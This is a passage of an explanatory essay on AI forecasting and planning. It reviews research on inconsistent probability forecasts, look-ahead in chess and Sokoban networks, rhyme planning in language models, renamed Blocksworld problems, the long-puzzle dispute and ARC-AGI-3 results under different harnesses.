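Some forecasting errors can be detected before the outcome is known, because the probabilities are inconsistent with each other. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, and so must those of a complete set of alternatives. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, and a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% than by at least 1%.

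Inconsistent forecasts are always less accurate than they could be. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5, which add up to 1.2. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared error over both questions then falls from 0.17 to 0.16 if it rains, and from 0.37 to 0.36 if it stays dry. In general, when the sum differs from 1 by d, correcting each probability by d/2 lowers the average squared error by d²/4, whatever happens.

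Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions and related ones that another model wrote. The probabilities GPT-5.1 gave for an event and its negation should sum to 1, but they typically missed by about 0.22 (an average squared gap of 0.047). For sets of three or more alternatives, the typical miss was about 0.47. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately, so the procedure didn't make it compare its answers.

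Yuan and colleagues then compared ways to repair the forecasts:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the sum rules |
|---|---|---|
| Moving forecasts to the nearest consistent values | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking an untrained model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Training a small model to reconcile forecasts and reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

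The second method removed every consistency violation but made the forecasts worse, so consistency alone does not guarantee accuracy. The trained model's improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7% when it was not given GPT-5.1's reasoning. That reasoning apparently contained relevant evidence that GPT-5.1 had found for one question but not used for the others.

Yuan and colleagues treat the inconsistencies as an example of language models' wider failure to maintain a coherent world model. That is plausible, but averaging ten runs removed much of the inconsistency, so some of it was random variation between runs. The result also fits neither reading well. If GPT-5.1 answered every question by running a single accurate simulator, its answers should agree much better. Inconsistency does not rule out general intelligence, though, because human forecasters also misapply probability at times, as Telling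 the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out.

### A broad ability or a broad set of regularities

The range of subjects supports the general-intelligence reading. The spring tournament covered elections, epidemics, company results, space and law. Unlike a weather model, the same bot answered questions in all of these fields and had to weigh news that appeared after its training. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes the company's bot reading election results in Amharic for one question and following Vatican newsletters for another.

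On the simulator reading, human affairs are more regular than they look. Governments usually survive the month and share prices usually stay near where they were, so a system that finds the latest news and adjusts historical frequencies to fit can forecast many events well. The same author gives this reading some support. He now thinks hard-to-quantify judgment matters less in forecasting than he once believed, and he sees AI's main advantage in its speed and its ability to base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. If he is right, matching the superforecasters requires less general intelligence than people assumed.

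The forecasts depend heavily on search. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, calls effective search arguably the most critical component of forecasting. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse without search in a live test. If that ratio applies to the 64 live questions on which the full system scored 0.1002, the score without search was about 0.36, worse than answering 50% every time. But people would also forecast badly if they had read no news for months, so the drop doesn't show that the models merely retrieve answers.

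A better test gives models the evidence but no search engine. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Models received a report on an invented world at turn 60 and forecast events up to turn 270. They almost always answered questions about the report correctly. On 4,655 yes-or-no forecasting questions, the Brier scores of nine selected models ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.250, so even the best model did only a little better. The ranking of 30 models correlated at 0.43 with their ranking on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions. Some forecasting skill apparently carries over to an invented world, but much less than one would expect from the real-world scores. People may find it just as hard. In a pilot with ten participants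 and 24 questions about quantities, the crowd did no better than if it had spread its probabilities evenly.

Freeciv can also be used to score forecasts about interventions. Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed a civilisation's government or added 500 gold to its treasury, and played on. Telling the nine models about the change improved their Brier scores on average, by 0.013 to 0.062. But in a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5's score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360 when it was told about the change of government, while an irrelevant condition made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model responded to the content of the intervention and not just the wording, but it evidently misjudged the consequences. They describe these pilots as demonstrations only.

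Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions about the real world than on ordinary ones. An example of a conditional question is how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts at the institute expected the systems to improve gradually and thought they still trailed the top superforecasters.

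Forecasting models that work with numbers have a similar weakness. A shop that raises its prices before busy holidays sells most when prices are high, so a model can forecast its sales accurately and still get the effect of a price rise wrong. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) found that when prices responded to demand, more data improved the forecasts but not the estimated effect of price. In *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026), simple probes could recover much of the true effect from inside two such models, although their forecasts did not reflect it. These results show that a model can forecast accurately and still predict causal effects poorly. They don't show that language models must fail in the same way, because the models tested don't process news or reason in words.

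There is less evidence on events without precedents. Market questions include one-off events, but many are nearly settled when the forecasters see them. Progress in AI may be a better example, because historical frequencies have been a poor guide to it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. It says that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. Relying too heavily on the past could explain these underestimates. But human superforecasters made the same mistake, so it does not show that the models lack an ability people have.

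## Whether trained models plan by looking ahead or by recall

A planner has to choose an action as well as predict, and it can find a good one in at least three ways. In *search*, it runs a world model forward from the present and compares the predicted outcomes. With a *condensed policy*, it follows a rule learned in training from earlier search, so it can act well without looking ahead again. In *retrieval*, it finds a similar solved problem and copies the solution.

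### One maze, three methods

Suppose a program starts in room S of a small maze and has to reach cheese in room C. It can go through room A, which takes two moves, or through rooms B and D, which takes three.

A search program has a map of which rooms connect, compares the two routes and goes through A. A second program has a table of rules, such as "in S, go to A" and "in A, go to C", which an engineer made by running the search program once from every room. A third has a file of solved mazes and copies the route A, C from the nearest match. All three take the same route, so an observer can't tell them apart.

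Now someone either closes the door between A and C or moves the cheese to D, and tells each program about the change.

| Method | Original maze | Door between A and C closed | Cheese moved to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A, C | B, D, C | B, D |
| Condensed policy | A, C | A, then stuck | A, C |
| Retrieval | A, C | A, then stuck | A, C |

These tests work only if the change is new to the program. The third program would pass if its file contained a maze with that door closed. A condensed policy would also pass if it took the doors and the position of the cheese as inputs and had trained on enough variations. This maze has five doors and four possible places for the cheese, so a file with 128 entries would cover every case. A maze with 40 doors has about a trillion combinations of open and closed doors, and a program that handles new ones reliably has to work out most of its routes.

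Failure can mislead too, because a search program with an out-of-date model will also walk into the closed door.

### Tolman's rats and other narrow planners

Psychologists call the closed door a *detour* test and the change in the reward a *revaluation* test. Both draw heavily on the work of the psychologist Edward Tolman, who argued that rats learn a map of a maze, not just a sequence of turns.

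In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik trained rats in a maze with three routes to food. The short and middle routes shared their last stretch. When the experimenters blocked that stretch, most rats ran into the block, turned back and took the longest route. A rat with only a fixed order of preference would have tried the middle route next, but the same block closed it. (The random detours that defeated the taxi transformer trained on shortest routes are a harsher version of this test.)

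In 1949 Tolman and Henry Gleitman tested revaluation with rats that had found food at both ends of a T-shaped maze. The experimenters put each rat directly into one of the end boxes and shocked it there. When returned to the start, most rats turned towards the other end, although neither turn had ever led to a shock.

Practice can turn such planning into habit. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them ill after they ate the pellets. Rats that had earned about 100 pellets pressed less afterwards, but in Adams's experiments, rats that had earned about 500 kept pressing, as a system following the table of rules in the maze example would.

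An animal can also look ahead in one domain without being a general planner. *Portia* is a jumping spider that hunts other spiders. In experiments by Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson, it inspected two routes from a perch and usually chose the one that led to its prey, even when that meant first walking away from the prey and losing sight of it. In a 2007 study by Caroline Raby and colleagues, western scrub jays hid food in the evening in the room where they had learned to expect no breakfast. Both results are good evidence of planning, but they don't show that the spider or the jay can plan in general. Likewise, evidence that a network looks ahead supports the inference from a world model to planning, but not from planning to general ability.

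### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program based on a neural network, normally combines search with a network that suggests moves. During training, Leela plays against itself, and the network learns to predict how often the search examined each move (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). The trained network is therefore a condensed policy in the strict sense.

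Such a policy can be very strong without any search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela's network alone has a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess. However, it rated only about 2,100 to 2,300 when Sandmann and colleagues entered it there with some randomness in its opening moves. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer to predict the evaluations of the chess program Stockfish. Without search, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people.

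Jessica Hamrick and colleagues studied in 2021 how much planning contributes to model-based agents like MuZero. They switched planning on and off separately during learning and during action, in environments that included Go, Sokoban and simulated robots. Planning helped most during learning, where it produced better experience and targets for the policy. Planning during action added comparatively little in most environments. An agent can therefore become skilled through planning in training but plan little when it acts. They also found that planning alone was not enough for strong generalisation.

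However, a condensed policy may contain look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues looked for it using chess puzzles with one winning line. In their example, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A player could find the knight move by foreseeing the checkmate, or by recognising a familiar pattern without looking ahead.

Leela's network keeps a separate representation for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network. They then ran the original position again, replacing one square's representation with the one from the changed position. This technique, *activation patching*, shows how much the network's choice of move depends on that square's representation.

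h4 should matter much to the choice of the knight move only if the network takes the future into account. Replacing the representation of the later move's square lowered the winning move's probability from, for example, 50% to 13%. Replacing that of the most influential unrelated square would have lowered it only to about 37%. In another test, the researchers cut just the connection that carries information from the later move's square to the first move's, one of about 1.5 million such connections. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this would lower a 50% probability to below 18%.

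This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but only for certain positions. Jenner and colleagues cut 900,000 puzzles to 22,500, mostly by discarding those that a weaker network could solve. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and processes more than one line of play, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

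Sandmann and colleagues then showed that Leela may look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They read off the network's top-ranked move after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles the right move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, ranked first in a middle layer, but a quieter move had replaced it by the final layer. Patching showed that look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and many of the lost solutions required a sacrifice. When the researchers weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of a separate set of such puzzles.

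Leela's own search spent an average of 93.1% of its effort on the right move in these puzzles, so the training target does not explain the mistake. The preference for safety probably comes from ordinary games, where it is usually sensible. The network therefore combines look-ahead with something like habit, and a wrong answer doesn't prove that it failed to look ahead.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

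Leela's network learned from a search program, but a network can also learn to plan from rewards alone. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban-playing agent whose designers gave it no explicit world model.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read from the network, for each square, which way the agent would later move onto it and which way it would push a box off it. Together, the probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent abandoned some when they ran into an obstacle.

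To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the signal for "never" to the squares of the short route and the signal for the correct direction at the start of the long one.

| What the researchers changed | Agent took the long route | Same test with random signals |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

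The ranges cover the network's three layers. The plans also improved when the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move, as expected if it was still searching. In some examples the researchers added or removed walls during a level, and the agent changed its plan. This is a detour test like the closed door in the maze, but these were selected examples with no overall success rate.

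Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a closely related network. They found 59 internal channels that store future moves. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. The connections between the storage channels encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a transition function. When a planned path hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so another path can take over.

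The theorem about general agents does not show whether an agent plans with the world model that its policy encodes. In the Sokoban network, researchers have found part of such a model and observed it building the plans that the agent follows.

The mechanism also works on boards larger than the 10×10 ones used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to solve a 40×40 level by strengthening, by a factor of 1.4, the connections that extend its plans. But the level was still Sokoban, and a network that has learned what happens when someone pushes a box has no way to plan in a game with different pieces.

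### Rhymes and articles

Language models have a much wider range, but the evidence of planning inside them is weaker. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyme. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

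The researchers then suppressed some of these features. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme, it ended in "jaguar". They also inserted other words into 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time, often rewriting the rest of the line to fit. But they found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

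Researchers have since looked for the same kind of planning in models that anyone can download. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if an internal representation causes it to produce the planned word later and also shapes the words that lead up to it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must choose "an" instead of "a" because it is going to write "accountant".

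In a test of five Qwen-3 models, the two smallest always chose "a" over "an". The largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, and suppressing its features for words like "accountant" made it less accurate. On rhymes, the models often identified a suitable word early but rarely adapted the line to reach it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use the information about a coming rhyme that a probe can find in their internal states. In the larger models of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the internal state at the line break with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, 63% of the lines switched to the new rhyme. In every other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, almost none did, because the model kept taking the rhyme from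 the last word of the first line instead of using the information at the line break.

*What's the plan?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of planning. Its researchers adjusted the internal states of 23 open models and could change both the rhyme and the words before it. Ma and Rui could also redirect the largest models of the other two families, but only at the rhyme word. So the models may well prepare for a rhyme without storing a plan at the line break.

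Choosing a rhyme a few words ahead is a modest form of planning. It involves a goal and some preparation, but none of these experiments shows a language model comparing the consequences of several courses of action, as the Sokoban agent appears to do.

Current models can also plan in the reasoning they write before an answer, but these plans may be imitation too. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model on examples in which an agent describes what will happen next. The model learned to write such passages, but its predictions were poor. It did better when an earlier stage of training taught it, from many records of completed tasks, what tends to follow from an action. Text that looks like foresight is therefore weak evidence that a model looks ahead, unless someone checks its predictions.

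### Planning problems with the names removed

Testers can check for one kind of retrieval by renaming everything in a problem. In Blocksworld, a planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Replacing "block", "pick up" and "stack" with random strings doesn't change the rules, so a classical planner, which searches through formally defined actions, performs exactly as before. A model that relies on remembering texts about blocks should do worse.

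Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved about a third of their Blocksworld planning problems and almost none after they disguised the words. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, solved nearly all the ordinary problems and about half the disguised ones. These problems were small, with at most five blocks.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used far larger problems, including some in Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

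| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

The claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date. Renaming made GPT-5 succeed about a quarter less often but Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% less often, so the newer model depends much less on familiar words.

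The model might still have recognised familiar problems by their structure. Its written reasoning shows that it often did so in four of the eight domains, including Sokoban and Blocksworld. Its successes fell from 104 to 97 in those four domains, and from 141 to 134 in the four it never identified. If its success depended on recognising the domain, we would expect a much larger fall in the domains it didn't identify.

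The results by domain say more about the method. These are the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the best classical planner, out of 45:

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 14 | 22 |
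| Spanner | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport | 30 | 34 | 33 |

Corrêa and colleagues note that the language models do especially well where plans repeat the same pattern of actions, as in Childsnack and Spanner. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks. This method works for any number of blocks and needs almost no search. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, the classical planner does much better than the language models.

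Much of the models' success may therefore come from finding or remembering a good recipe and carrying it out. That is more flexible than copying a solved case, because the model has to fit the recipe to a new problem. But giving the parts of a problem random names leaves its rules unchanged, and a model may have learned those rules, or similar ones, in training. Success on renamed problems is evidence against retrieval by familiar words, but it doesn't rule out a condensed policy.

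The models also used far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core. The test accepted any valid plan, but classical planners still have a clear advantage at finding the shortest one.

### The dispute over long puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models break down when a puzzle gets long enough. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

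Shojaee and colleagues found that models without extended reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning helped at medium sizes. Beyond a certain size, the success rate of both fell to zero. The reasoning models wrote less as they approached that size, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. Giving them the solution method didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

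*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test confused planning with typing. Suppose each move takes 10 tokens to write and a model gets 99.9% of moves right:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list | Chance of a list without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

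Under these assumptions, the list of moves for 13 disks exceeds the allowance. The success rate drops sharply well before 13 disks, even though the model's skill at each move stays the same. A sharp drop in complete solutions is therefore weak evidence of a sharp drop in reasoning.

In the reply, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and two other models were asked for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and they almost always wrote a correct one. This shows that they knew the method, but it's weak evidence of planning because the program is a standard textbook exercise. Listing the moves is also a poor test of planning, since a player who knows the method only has to follow it carefully.

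Another criticism concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river without certain combinations being left together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so failing it shouldn't count against a model. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited their claim to fewer than six pairs, and report the collapse at three pairs. Three pairs with a boat for two need only 11 crossings, so neither unsolvable puzzles nor the output limit can explain that failure. Part of the original finding therefore still holds for the models of early 2025.

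Newer models can write much longer plans. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps, more than the 1,023 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. But models still struggle with long sequences. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in a test with nine kinds of puzzle, and reports that performance collapses sharply once a solution exceeds the number of steps over which a model can keep track of the puzzle's state. Choosing a wrong move and losing track of the position are different errors. *LEAD* (2026) proposes separating them by giving the model the best strategy and making it write down both the move and the resulting position at every step.

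Similar declines appear in tasks other than puzzles. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional worlds in which one event has to set off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high with 13 stages as with a few. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's program for coding agents.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) compared two frontier models with and without a tool for running code, on problems requiring more and more dependent steps. Both models collapsed on the longest problems without the tool, but their accuracy per step stayed much more stable with it. These models could hand the whole calculation to a program, unlike the agents that gained little from a ready-made simulator.

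A model that writes and runs a search program can plan, even if its own network never looks many steps ahead. The program will find a good route only if the model gives it the right rules. For the Tower of Hanoi, the model can recall the rules or read them in the prompt, but in an unfamiliar game it would first have to discover them.

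## Whether the ability carries over to unfamiliar environments

In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games, a model has to discover the rules by playing. ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet co-founded, released the test in March 2026. Over the next eight months the best score rose from 0.5% to 100%.

### A game without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, a model's prompt contains little more than the fact that it is playing a game and an instruction to win. The game does not advance until the player acts. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

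The paper lists four abilities that the games require: exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. Suppose a level shows a red square, some walls, a white tile and two yellow shapes, one of them on its side. The player explores by pressing keys, which turn out to move the red square, and by stepping on the tile to see what happens. It models the game by inferring that each step on the tile turns one yellow shape by 90 degrees. It sets a goal by guessing that the level will end when the two shapes match. It plans by finding a short route that crosses the tile the right number of times, and changes the route if something unexpected happens. The Blocksworld problems supplied both the rules and the goal, so they tested only planning.

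The designers left letters, numbers and recognisable pictures out of the games, so that players need only basic knowledge of objects, geometry, simple physics and things that pursue goals. They also checked that the games differ, and considered two too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55. These are called semi-private because the models reach them over the internet, so the contents could leak. ARC Prize keeps the last 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

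### How the score works

A player's score on a level is

(human baseline ÷ actions the player used)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. The baseline is the number of actions that the middle-ranked person needed, among those who completed the level at their first attempt. Later levels count for more. In this invented game, a model completes three levels of five:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score |
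|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 25 | not completed | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | not completed | 0 |

The weighted average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.75) ÷ 15, or 15%. If the model had matched the baseline on the three levels it completed, it would have scored 40%. The test also stops a model that uses five times the human median on a level. A model with some understanding of a game can therefore still get a low score.

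ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

### The results in 2026

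| Month | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

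The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later ones are from its *Results*. *Results* doesn't name the harness, the software that controls what input the model gets and what it can store. But its 99.95% score for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter figure, so the October and November scores probably shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

Early models often failed because they treated an unfamiliar game as one they already knew. Gregory Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that they would decide they were playing Battleships or Pac-Man and couldn't drop the idea. Lukas Donkers, one of the game designers, said his personal view was that only a system built on a completely new paradigm would saturate the test, because existing ones "regurgitate and recombine information". The later scores count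 heavily against that forecast, since the models that reached them came from the same companies' established product lines.

Models that did well on Chollet's older puzzles did not always do well on the games. In ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of his coloured-grid test, the player sees worked examples and doesn't have to explore. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on the puzzles and 72.4% on the games. Inferring a rule from given examples is evidently easier for some models than working out what to try.

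### What the two harnesses differ in

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. After each action, the model keeps only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and summarises a long history to make room.

In July, OpenAI reported that under the official harness of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again at every step. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for only about 42 snapshots of the grid even at one character per cell. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

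For Astra, the difference was larger. ARC Prize ran it at several settings for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did almost equally well at every setting when its earlier reasoning was available. When it wasn't, the score varied widely with the setting and was far lower even at the maximum. Astra therefore did worse in the Standard harness mostly because it couldn't remember what it had already worked out. This fits Yamin and colleagues' theorem about what an agent has to remember when nobody tells it which environment it is in.

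The Provider Adapter contains nothing about the games, so it can't have supplied their rules, but some other harnesses do supply help. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the score was 0% with or without the harness. A gain that appears in only some games suggests that the harness's designers supplied part of the solution.

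According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers but rejects harnesses made for the test. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result but maintains that a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness. That harness is the fairer way to compare companies, but the Provider Adapter seems more relevant to whether a system can learn an unknown game, since the human testers also remembered their own thoughts. The ability belongs to a model together with a working memory, so a score for one without the other is a poor measure of it.

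### How Astra played

Nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, but Astra's own notes are visible. ARC Prize found that Astra described the games in a compact shorthand it made up as it went along. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that on turn 5 the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other notes record how objects interact, which point on the screen operates which mechanism, and the order in which to extend or shorten several parts. ARC Prize calls these notes symbolic world models.

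A model can write convincing notes without understanding a game, so its play is better evidence of understanding than its notes. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

Such efficiency is hard to reach by trying actions blindly. The winner of a 2025 preview competition was a network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture and used this to guide its search. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, so a system can earn some credit without a good model of the rules. But it tried as many actions as it could to find a winning combination, and the squared ratio penalises using so many.

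In a separate experiment, Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added the rules of combat, and then modelled the moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what it saw, which is the kind of check the robot on the polished floor needed. By contrast, most of the older agents that Qian and colleagues tested did worse when they had a perfect simulator. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no such tools, so Astra's result reflects the model and the tools together.

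Despite its advantage, Astra cost much more per game than human testers. The 99.9% result cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. Human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

### A new task after free exploration

In ARC-AGI-3, a player learns a game while trying to win it, so it may learn only what winning requires, as MuZero's model does. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, a procedure that separates learning about an environment from pursuing a goal in it. An agent first explores the environment for as long as it chooses, with no goal or reward. It knows what type of task will follow, but not the details, and it can return the environment to its starting state at any time.

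Their test, AutumnBench, applies the procedure to 43 small grid worlds, with three types of task in each:

- The agent watches a sequence with parts of the picture hidden, then chooses which of six options fills the gap in the last frame.
- The agent acts in a version of the world in which one rule changes, and has to report when the change first shows.
- The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to start again.

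A world model should help with all three tasks, while a policy learned for a single goal would help with one at most. The second task also tests whether an agent notices that its model has stopped working.

| Model | Hidden part | Rule change | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
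| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |

The human score of 90.2% reflects the 80th percentile of the twenty people who tried each problem, rather than an average participant. Warrier and colleagues used this percentile to allow for participants who made little effort. On a pass-or-fail task, a problem would count as solved even if only five of the twenty people solved it. Each model had a single attempt. The gap between typical people and models must therefore be smaller than these figures suggest.

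On the planning task, a program that chose actions at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal with an average probability of 40%, better than every model in the table except Opus 4.6. Guessing among the six options on the first task would score 17%.

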